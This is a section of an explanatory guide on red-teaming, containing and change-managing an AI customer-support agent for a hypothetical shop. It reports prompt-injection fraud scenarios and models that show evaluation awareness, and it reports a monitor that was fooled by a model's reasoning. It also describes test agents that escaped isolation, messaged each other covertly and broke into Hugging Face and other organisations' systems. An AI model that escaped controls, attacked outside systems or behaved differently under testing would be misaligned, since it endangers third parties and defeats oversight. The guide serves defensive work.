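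The summary at the front of a system card deserves particular caution. In June, Anthropic highlighted that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, objected that the same card disclosed weaker protection against prompt injection without prominence and under a reassuring headline. Cards also go out of date quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the next one in November, so a shop that has moved to Fable 5.2 needs the figures for that model.

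### Tools and guidance

Open tools can do much of the repetitive work. Four well-known ones automate different parts of a campaign:

| Tool | What it automates |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Running test tasks for models and agents, scoring the results and keeping logs |
| garak | Sending a library of known attacks to a model and flagging bad replies |
| PyRIT | Building attacks, including conversations in which an attacking model revises its messages |
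| promptfoo | Generating attacks for a particular application and rerunning them before a release |

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, suits a team that wants to write its own scenarios and checks. Nvidia's garak is quicker to start with but covers mostly known attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT is more for specialists who want components for building their own tests. Promptfoo is probably the easiest for the shop's developers to add to their release process.

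The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is a ready-made agent test for Inspect. The institute, now CAISI, repaired faulty AgentDojo tasks, removed poor ones, and added attacks that steal large amounts of data or run malicious programs. Its staff needed several days for such repairs and extensions, which suggests how much work a free test suite can involve. According to the US government's data catalogue, the suite was last modified in February 2025 and is updated irregularly. It is still useful for checking old weaknesses, but the shop shouldn't expect it to contain this year's attacks.

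Before adopting any tool, the shop should check who owns it now, whether its attack library is still growing, and whether it sends test data to an outside service. A model developer that owns a test tool has an interest in the results. No tool includes a check for which refunds the shop's policy allows, so the shop has to write one itself.

The shop can find other things to test in the *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. The guide divides tests into four areas: the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. The red-team campaign against the support agent mainly tests the application. Even if it finds no problems, the shop will still know little about the other areas, such as whether the order database accepts unauthorised connections.

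### How a clean result can mislead

Test suites become less useful over time. The competition's organisers share successful attacks with the developers of the models concerned, who can use them to strengthen the next version. This benefits users, but a later model may then resist the old attacks much better than new ones. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark with 15 attempts. The rate was 6.5% in September, after Gray Swan had added newer attacks. The rate for Opus 5 was also higher in September. Some requests in the September test went to an older model, but attacks on that model were slightly less successful, so this doesn't explain the rise.

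A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI lists this "evaluation awareness" as a limitation of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) warns that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to rule this awareness out, because when Anthropic examined the internal workings of Fable 5.1's underlying model, it found signs of awareness that the model had not put into words.

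At the shop, an order numbered 12345 from "Test Customer" or an inbox containing nothing but fraud would be an obvious clue that this is a test. The agent might then be more careful than usual, and the test would understate its failure rate. It might instead be less careful, if it treats the money as imaginary. More realistic tests reduce the problem. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation in which OpenAI tried the model on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The shop could take old customer e-mails, remove the personal details and plant attacks in about 1% of them. If the same attacks succeed much more or less often there than in the artificial inbox, the shop should trust the realistic result.

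Even a realistic inbox won't help if the copy runs on different settings from the live agent. Gray Swan found that some Claude tests labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because Anthropic had changed a default setting. In the corrected graphical-interface tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without.

Safeguards can also make the copy differ from the product. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a coding result from June in which 0.41% of attack attempts succeeded against the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the misuse filter on, as in the product, and the rate was 9.70%. The filter had passed 99% of the requests that received a valid response to Opus 4.8, so the test mostly measured the older model. But Opus 4.8's rate in June was only 2.09%, so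 the filter can't explain the whole increase, and the attacks or the settings must also have differed. Without a record of both, a tester can't tell how much of a change comes from the system.

A test report is more useful if it lists each route from an input to a harmful outcome, with the number of independent attacks tried and the number that succeeded. Readers can then see which routes nobody tested. Reports often give the total number of prompts as a sign of thoroughness, but 10,000 e-mails asking a shop's AI system for refunds test only one route.

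Many campaigns end when the budget runs out, whether or not the red team has run out of ideas. In the public competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing down. The shop should decide in advance how much testing effort to require for each outcome, based on what an attacker could gain, and report that effort beside the result, such as two specialists for five days and 8,000 automated attempts. If the money runs out while the red team is still finding new ways to get refunds, the agent has failed the test. The shop can then pay for more fixes and testing, or reduce what the agent could misuse.

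## Limiting what the system is able to do

The shop accepts at most one successful export of its customer records per 24,000 attempts. It would need about 72,000 tests without a successful export to show that its support agent stays within that limit, but an engineer can delete the export tool in an afternoon. A malicious e-mail may still lead the agent to request the whole customer database, but no program will carry out the request. Deleting the tool is a deterministic control, a restriction that ordinary software enforces whatever text the model produces.

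### What code can guarantee

Suppose a customer e-mails a shop to request a refund on a kettle bought a year ago, but the shop's policy allows only 30 days. The model may refuse because its instructions mention the policy. A guardrail (a filter on a model's inputs or outputs, often itself a model) may block the e-mail as suspicious. The refund tool may also have code that rejects the request by comparing the order date with today's date. Testers can only estimate how often the model and the guardrail will work, and their estimates apply only to the attacks and versions they tested. The date check gives the same kind of guarantee as a parameterised query, because an engineer can read the code and know what it will do with every request.

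The guarantee is narrow, though, because the date check doesn't detect dishonest refunds on newer orders. The guarantee also fails if the agent can pay refunds another way, or if somebody has switched off the check without telling the engineer.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, published a proposal to divide whole systems along these lines. The model, its data and its settings form one "plane", and the ordinary servers, gateways and logs form another. Each plane has its own controls and responsible team, which makes it clear who has to fix what. According to the proposal, the division also keeps the model's instability out of business logic, but it can only do so if code checks the model's output each time it passes to the other plane, as the date check does.

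### Permissions and identity

Under the principle of least privilege, the agent shouldn't have the export tool, because the monthly report that used it can run as a scheduled script with no model involved. Even without that tool, an attacker who hijacks the agent can collect orders one at a time if the look-up tool accepts any order number. The look-up tool should return only the orders of the customer who wrote, and it should get that customer's identity from the mail system, never from the model. Sender addresses are easy to forge, so the shop also needs the standard checks on incoming mail or a login link.

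Setting these limits is easy for the shop because refund work is predictable. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but they don't offer an answer. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments but no practice guide yet. The shop shouldn't wait for the project, which will start with agents inside companies and may take up public-facing ones later.

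NIST's post *Back to the Future* warns against letting an agent use a person's login. If the support agent used the login of the head of customer service, it could do everything she can, and nobody could tell from the logs which actions were hers and which were the agent's. The agent needs its own identity, with its own permissions and a record of who operates it.

The system also needs credentials that expire. Anyone who obtains a permanent access key can use it, and developers often leave such keys in settings files and logs. The shop's server could instead issue a token at the start of each case that expires after ten minutes and works only for one customer's orders. NIST also mentions tokens that work only together with a secret key, so that a copied token is useless by itself. The software around the model should attach the token to each tool call, because a model that never receives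 the token can't reveal it.

These restrictions limit what an attacker gains by hijacking an agent, but they do not stop the agent from misusing the access it does have, because its credentials are valid.

### Separating untrusted text from actions

An attacker can normally steal data through an agent only if the agent reads text from an outsider, has access to sensitive data, and can send that data out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft. The shop's agent has to read and answer customers' e-mails, so the shop lets it see only the orders of the customer it is answering.

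For refunds, the shop could go further and split the work. A model with no tools reads the e-mail and can only fill in a form with an order number and one of six reasons for the refund. Ordinary code checks the form against the order database and approves or rejects the refund. The form has no field for a claim such as that a manager approved the refund yesterday. If it had a free-text field and another model read it, text from the e-mail could again influence the outcome. Customers can still falsely say that a kettle is broken, as they can to a human clerk.

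Software can also track where text came from, so that the rules for an agent's actions can depend on the source. Booth and colleagues list this among the subjects their project may explore. The shop could, for example, block changes to the agent's memory whenever the agent has read an outside e-mail.

An allowlist lists the permitted destinations or actions and blocks everything else. The agent might be allowed to reply only to the address on the order, and to open only the websites of the shop and its couriers. The leak from Claude's memory happened because a similar list also allowed links on pages Claude had already opened, so the shop should keep its list short and test it by trying to get around it.

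### Caps and delays

The agent's $200 limit applies to each refund, so it doesn't limit the total loss over a month. In the scenario where a working e-mail spreads, the shop lost $200,000 through 1,000 refunds that were all within the limit. If honest refunds come to about $2,000 a day (40 refunds averaging $50), the shop could set a daily cap of $3,000 in the refund tool. Fraud could then cost at most $60,000 over 20 working days, and only if nobody asked why the agent kept reaching the cap. If staff investigate on the first day, the shop can lose at most $3,000.

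The refund tool has to add up the refunds for each order, because five refunds of $200 on one $1,000 order would each pass a check on single payments. If ten copies of the agent each keep their own count, the real cap is $30,000 instead of $3,000. The tool should also send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, so that a fraudster can't collect money for somebody else's purchase.

A delay can make an action reversible. If the shop holds each refund for a day before the money leaves, staff can cancel a batch of fraudulent ones. Deleted records can stay in a recoverable folder for a month. The gym-booking assistant in the Australian case lacked this protection, since it could not put the other customer back on the waiting list. But a delay cannot help once private data has left the company, so the shop needs stricter limits on disclosures than on refunds.

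### Human approval and its fatigue

The shop could have an employee approve every refund. At the assumed rates, the agent would propose about four fraudulent refunds a month among 800 honest ones. After a few weeks of approving nearly everything, many people would stop reading the requests closely. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send login requests to a victim's phone until the victim approves one.

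NIST gives no figures for how often tired reviewers miss a bad request. The shop can measure this by mixing made-up fraudulent requests in with the real ones. If the employee catches half the fraud, the monthly loss falls from $800 to $400. At one minute per refund, reviewing takes about 13 hours a month, which at $30 an hour costs about as much as it saves.

Approval works better when the shop reserves it for unusual or expensive actions. If only refunds above $100 need it, the employee might see three a day and have time to check them. Fraudsters who learn of the threshold will ask for $99, but each success will then cost the shop half as much. The screen should show the order record instead of the agent's summary, because an e-mail that deceived the agent may have affected the summary too. NIST also mentions the option of having a person approve a plan in advance instead of each step.

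Specialists misjudge warnings too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's test agents on 27 June, and that on-call staff let the test continue. About two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers at the company dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. Fatigue may not have caused either mistake, but both show that a person with the power to stop something may not use it.

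Researchers seldom build human review into agents that do security work, such as finding flaws or testing networks. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 100 papers on these agents. In 5% of the papers, the agent needs a person's input at set points, and in 8% a person monitors or approves the outcome. Only 5% measure whether the agent stays within its authorised scope. These are research agents, mostly run on test systems, so the percentages don't show how companies run commercial ones.

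### What the shop gives up

Most of these controls make the agent less useful to somebody.

| Control | What it limits | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No export tool | Theft of all records at once | The agent can no longer produce the monthly report |
| Look-ups only of the sender's own orders | Leaks of other customers' data | Help for people who write from a new address or received a gift |
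| A form between the e-mail and the refund | Instructions hidden in e-mails | Automatic handling of unusual cases |
| Daily refund cap | The loss from a fraud that spreads | Prompt refunds after a faulty batch of kettles |
| One-day delay | Refunds that staff can't cancel | A day of every customer's time |
| Approval above $100 | Large fraudulent refunds | Staff time |

The first two controls cost little and protect against the loss that could close the business, so the shop should adopt them regardless of its test results. The cap also costs little, but an attacker who uses it up by noon will leave honest customers waiting. The form is harder to justify because it would send every odd request to staff to reduce a fraud loss of about $800 a month, which the shop has already decided it can afford.

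OpenAI faced a worse trade-off with ChatGPT, because the user's research task needed both private e-mail and the open web.

### How much a guardrail adds

Suppose the shop puts a guardrail in front of the agent that misses 10% of attacks, while the model yields to 2%. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the guardrail, and 20 would fool the model. If the two fail independently, the model yields to 2% of the 100, so two attacks succeed:

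0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2%

But the 20 attacks that fool the model may all be among the 100 that the guardrail misses. Then all 20 succeed, and the rate is still 2%. The general formula is

combined rate = share the guardrail misses × share of those missed attacks that fool the model

If the two defences fail independently, 2% of attacks get past both, and the shop's expected loss from 200 attacks a month is $80. If the guardrail misses every attack that the other defence misses, the share rises to 20% and the loss to $800. The guardrail may therefore prevent most of the loss or none of it.

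A monitor is likely to share some failures with the model it watches, because a believable lie can deceive both and attackers keep the wordings that get through. For example, when Anthropic tested its monitors in September 2026 on recordings of real incidents, it found that one type, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that reasoning.

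Published results also suggest that a guardrail's miss rate varies with the model it protects. In the coding tests against Gray Swan's stronger attacker, Anthropic's injection safeguards cut the attack success rate by about 78% for Claude Fable 5.1 but only 19% for Claude Sonnet 5. The shop therefore can't just multiply the agent's failure rate by a fixed miss rate for the guardrail. It has to attack the two together and count the attacks that get through both.

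A guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of the 19,800 honest e-mails a month will also hold up 198 of them, more than the 180 attacks it correctly blocks. That is tolerable if flagged e-mails go to staff. The guardrail is probably still worth having, but the shop should not count on a tenfold improvement that it hasn't measured. The refund cap limits the loss even when one e-mail fools both models, so it doesn't depend on the guardrail's accuracy.

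### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. To measure what the models could do, both companies had left off the safeguards that protect their public products. They relied on isolation to keep the tests harmless.

Anthropic's tests ran in an outside partner's environment, and the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in test records that its first search had missed.

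Nobody had checked before the tests that the connection was closed, and no monitor was ready to stop a test that went wrong. The instructions didn't define which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic admitted "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It now runs a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they execute, and it asks partners to check the isolation before every test. It also wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false.

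In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it put more blame on the models, which had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. Both explanations can be true, and the company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. In a simulated repeat of one of them, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models behaved better, but they still failed too often to justify leaving the connection open.

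OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they could all reach one internal service for installing software, which had its own internet connection. Agents exploited flaws in this service to exchange messages and get online. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but agents regained internet access the day the rebuild was finished.

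*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how far the isolation failed. It found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since introduced more isolated test environments and network controls meant to stop one compromised service from opening a route to the internet. It also requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in such tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. METR didn't examine that claim.

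The shop's agent has no instructions to hack anything, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but the shop can still learn from how the incidents began. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that can't finish its job within its permissions may look for a way around them. Tighter restrictions therefore make it more important to give the agent a permitted way to give up, such as a tool that passes the case to a person.

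### Checking that the controls are still there

If a software update restored the export tool by mistake, an attacker with the assumed success rate of 2% would obtain the records after about a week. The chance of an export in any year is therefore roughly the chance that somebody makes this mistake and nobody notices for a week.

If the limit is an average of one export in ten years, the shop can make one such mistake in ten years. If the limit is stricter, at a 10% chance of any export in ten years, the chance of the mistake can be about 1% each year. This is much easier to meet than a limit of letting through 1 attack in 228,000, because the shop can check for the mistake directly. Every morning a script can use the agent's own credentials to try to export an invented customer's record, refund $201 and look up a stranger's order. If any attempt succeeds, the script switches the agent off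 and alerts an engineer. One attempt at each is enough, because the same code with the same settings gives the same answer every time.

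## Deciding when a change requires new tests

A script that runs every morning can confirm that the shop's permissions and spending caps still work, but not that the agent still pays out on only 2% of fraudulent e-mails. The testers measured that rate on one model with one set of instructions and tools, and it may change when any of these do. A full red-team campaign after every small edit would cost more than the fraud it prevents, so the shop should decide in advance how much testing each kind of change requires.

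### How much to test after each change

After a change, the shop can skip testing, rerun its regression suite, or repeat the full campaign. It should rerun the suite after any change to the text or settings the model works with, because these can affect the model's decisions. If a change opens a new route from an outsider's text to a costly action, the shop should repeat the full campaign, because the suite contains no attacks on that route.

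| What changes | No retest | Regression suite | Full campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Never | Signs of an unannounced change | A new version or another supplier |
| Provider settings | Billing, log storage | Reasoning effort, temperature, reply length | Injection safeguards switched off |
| Instructions | Never | Any edit, even one line | A new task, such as settling complaints |
| Retrieved data | New orders | A rewritten refund policy | A source that outsiders can edit |
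| Memory | New notes of the usual kind | Notes kept for a year instead of 90 days | Notes shared between customers |
| Tools | A repair that leaves descriptions and results the same | A reworded description | A new tool |
| Permissions | Removal of one the agent never uses | A higher or lower refund limit | Access to new data or actions |
| Users | More customers of the same kind | Customers in a new country | People who have never ordered anything |

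A new model needs the full test campaign because its developer may have trained it on the attacks in the suite. Lowering the refund limit can also require new tests, because an agent that can no longer refund $150 might promise the money anyway or pay it in two parts.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper on EU law, adds organisational changes, such as new arrangements for human oversight. If the employee who approves refunds above $100 leaves and a busier colleague takes over, more fraud may get through even though nobody has changed the agent.

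### How many trials a release test needs

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a new model is easier to defraud than the old one. If the attack success rate rose from 2% to 4%, it would exceed the shop's 2.5% limit and double the expected loss to $1,600 a month. Testers look for such a rise by sending fraudulent e-mails to both versions and comparing how many succeed.

They first choose two error rates. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real rise of the chosen size, usually 80%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates, the number of trials for each version is approximately

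*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 trials per version. At 5 cents a trial, testing both versions costs $114 in model fees.

A check with 100 trials per version would usually miss a rise in the success rate of fraud attacks from 2% to 4%. It would find a statistically significant difference only about 11% of the time, and there is a 27% chance that no more attacks would succeed against the new version than against the old one. A check of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the new rate is at least about 12%.

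Sending the same e-mails to both versions can reduce the number needed. About 390 are enough if the new version fails on every e-mail that the old one fails on, but the shop still needs about 1,140 if the two versions' failures are unrelated. The shop should run the old version again on the same day as the new one, because last month's results may reflect different server software.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the versions are equally safe. Even with 1,140 trials of each version, the comparison would miss a doubling of the failure rate one time in five. It also can't show that the new version meets the 2.5% limit. To check that, the shop needs a confidence interval for the new version alone.

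Small changes can also add up. Ten edits that each raise the rate by 0.2 percentage points would take it from 2% to 4%, but a test of each version against the one before it would be unlikely to detect any of these increases. The shop should therefore compare each candidate with the last version that went through a full test campaign.

### False alarms from repeated checks

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still gives a false alarm one time in 20. A team that runs an independent test every week can expect two or three false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. Testing ten separate outcomes before a release gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A tester who checks the results after every tenth of the trials and stops at the first significant difference will get a false alarm about 19% of the time, rather than 5%.

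The usual remedy is a stricter significance level. Dividing 5% by 52 weekly tests gives about 0.1%, but this raises the number of trials per version to about 2,500. Repeating the test with new e-mails after each alarm, and acting only if the second result agrees, takes fewer trials and reduces false alarms to about one in eight years. However, both tests would detect a real doubling only 64% of the time, so the shop might need another week or two to notice it.

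### Releasing a new version in stages

After the release test, the shop can try the new version on real e-mails without letting it act, which is called shadow running. The live version answers the customers while the new version receives copies of the same e-mails. Nobody receives the new version's replies, and its refunds go to a dummy ledger. With 1,000 e-mails a day, the shop would soon notice if the new version refused many honest requests.

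Shadow running is much less useful for measuring fraud. The shop expects about ten attacks a day, so collecting 1,140 would take 114 working days. Customers also never receive the new version's replies, so the shop can't observe how they would respond, which matters when a fraudster needs several messages.

The shop can then release the new version gradually, for example to 5% of customers, then 25%, then everyone. In the scenario where a working e-mail costs the shop $200,000 in a month, a weakness that only the new version has would cost about $10,000 at the 5% stage. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each e-mail, to a version. Otherwise, a fraudster refused by one version could resend the message until the other answered.

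Rollback means returning to the previous version. The shop needs a saved copy of the instructions, tool descriptions and settings that worked with the old model, and a rule for when to roll back, such as when refunds hit the cap two days in a row. A rollback doesn't recover refunds already paid or remove notes that the new version wrote into the agent's memory. If the new version fixed a security hole, rolling back reopens it. The shop can roll back only while the supplier still offers the old model.

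### What pinning does and doesn't fix

Version pinning means naming an exact model version in every request, instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect to its newest model. The shop can then choose when to switch versions and finish its tests first. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic's stated policy is not to change a released model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without a new version number.

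Pinning a model's version doesn't prevent changes to the software that runs it. Willison reports that a faulty upgrade to Anthropic's serving software caused worse answers, malformed responses and trouble with tool calls for some users of Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025, while the version number stayed the same.

A pinned version also lasts only until the provider retires it. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). The company recorded this in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept receiving answers from the new model under the old model's name.

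The shop should put each model's retirement date in its inventory and start testing a replacement early enough to try another if the first is rejected. A company that downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, can keep it indefinitely, but has to maintain the servers and can't count on the developer to strengthen the model against new attacks.

### Faults that a supplier's tests missed

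Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods when its products got worse without a new model version. Both times, users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults from August and September 2025. In one, which began on 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. One of the other faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

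Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints until late in the month. Its benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Releasing changes to small groups first didn't prevent the problem either. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. One fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

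An average would have understated the harm to particular customers, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

The faults in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, came from ordinary product decisions:

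- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug deleted it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words. It withdrew the instruction four days later because coding quality had fallen.

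The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, but only when engineers removed the instructions line by line and used a broader set of evaluations. Such small drops are hard to see. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks, detecting a fall to 77% takes about 2,940 tasks per version at the usual error rates.

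Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It is also adding longer trial periods and gradual release for changes that might reduce the quality of Claude Code's work. Rajesh Jethwa, a software consultancy's technology chief quoted in LeadDev, observed that Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Customers who called the models directly were unaffected, so a company that builds its own agent can avoid this kind of fault by setting the effort level and instructions itself. Both accounts come from one supplier, and others may have similar faults that they don't publish.

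### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A customer can watch for changes to a model by sending it the same small request at regular intervals. Comparing the answers is a weak test, because they vary even when the model has not changed. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the software uses to pick each token. These reveal much more about the model than a single token does.

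*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for changes in a model. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the detector averages many requests and compares one period with the next. In tests on small open models, it often detected a single step of further training. Given a changed model and an unchanged one, it scored the changed one as more likely to have changed 91.5% of the time. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking a set of algebra questions.

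The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Testing at the 5% level would have produced about 19,000 false alarms, so they counted a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also met a minimum absolute size.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because about four fifths of the endpoints served such models. But these endpoints also changed more often, roughly once a year each, compared with about once every four years for endpoints serving closed models. The 19 endpoints run by OpenAI showed no changes. Open weights don't guarantee a stable service, because each hosting company chooses its own hardware and software and may compress the model to save money.

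Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected cases, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

Most providers don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that answered did. The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues detects model changes using only the output tokens. It looks for prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so repeated requests at temperature zero sometimes return one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

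To set up the method, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that get different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and each later check needs only three more. They found at least one usable prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, including the redirected Mistral model. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. But the method works best at temperature zero, which many current models no longer support, and it fails if the provider hides the start of the model's reasoning.

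The shop could use this idea by keeping a few ambiguous e-mails for which its agent grants a refund about half the time. If the refund rate rises from 50% to 70%, about 90 runs before the change and 90 after are enough to detect it with 80% power. Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure would take far more runs. At 5 cents a run, a nightly check of 90 runs costs $4.50.

A detected change may be harmless. For example, the provider may have moved to new hardware or made the model harder to attack. In one case, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. An alarm is therefore a reason to run the regression suite, and the decision to roll back should depend on the results. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8%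 of requests, a customer sending one test request an hour would have had about an 82% chance of reaching only correct servers on a given day.

### Three existing rules for changing systems

Regulators of medical devices, high-risk AI and bank models have each had to decide when a changed system needs a new assessment.

| | US medical devices | EU AI Act | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI-enabled devices | High-risk AI systems | Quantitative models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets |
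| No new assessment | Changes made according to an authorised plan | Changes foreseen in the original assessment | The bank decides |
| New assessment | A departure from the plan may need a new submission | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Depends on how often and how much the model changes |
| Generative AI | No separate rule | Included if the system is high-risk | Excluded |

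The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA has to authorise the plan before the manufacturer changes anything under it, according to RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the covered changes then need no new marketing application. An earlier draft of the guidance dealt only with machine learning, but the FDA widened the final version to AI-enabled device software in general, as *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes. The FDA's August 2025 summary of the current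 text doesn't mention generative AI.

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. If another company makes the change, it takes on the provider's duties. These rules apply only to high-risk systems. The shop's agent probably isn't high-risk, but a tool that ranks job applicants would be, even if it ran on the same model. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the postponed compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

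CERRE gives two examples of how hard the EU definition of substantial modification is to apply. When a vendor of recruitment software replaces the language model inside it, whether the change counts as substantial depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. In the second example, a hospital system that scores the risk of surgery gets an update within its approved plan. A separate system that uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds may then perform worse, although nobody has modified it. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE's proposals for them had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from predictable rules.

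US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The new guidance drops the earlier expectation of a yearly review, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank generally validates a model before first use, and the timing of later validation depends partly on how often and how extensively the model changes. The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks choose suitable controls for them through their own risk management. The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of such systems, according to the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

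The FDA's approach suits the shop best, because the shop would choose its tests before anyone is in a hurry to release. The shop can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet, but it can write down which test the model must pass and who may approve it. Under the bank guidance, a bank that must use a model before validation is complete should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The shop could do something similar if the supplier retires its model at short notice, by lowering the daily refund cap from $3,000 to $1,000 and sending the remaining requests to staff until the campaign is finished.

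## Monitoring the system in use and responding to incidents

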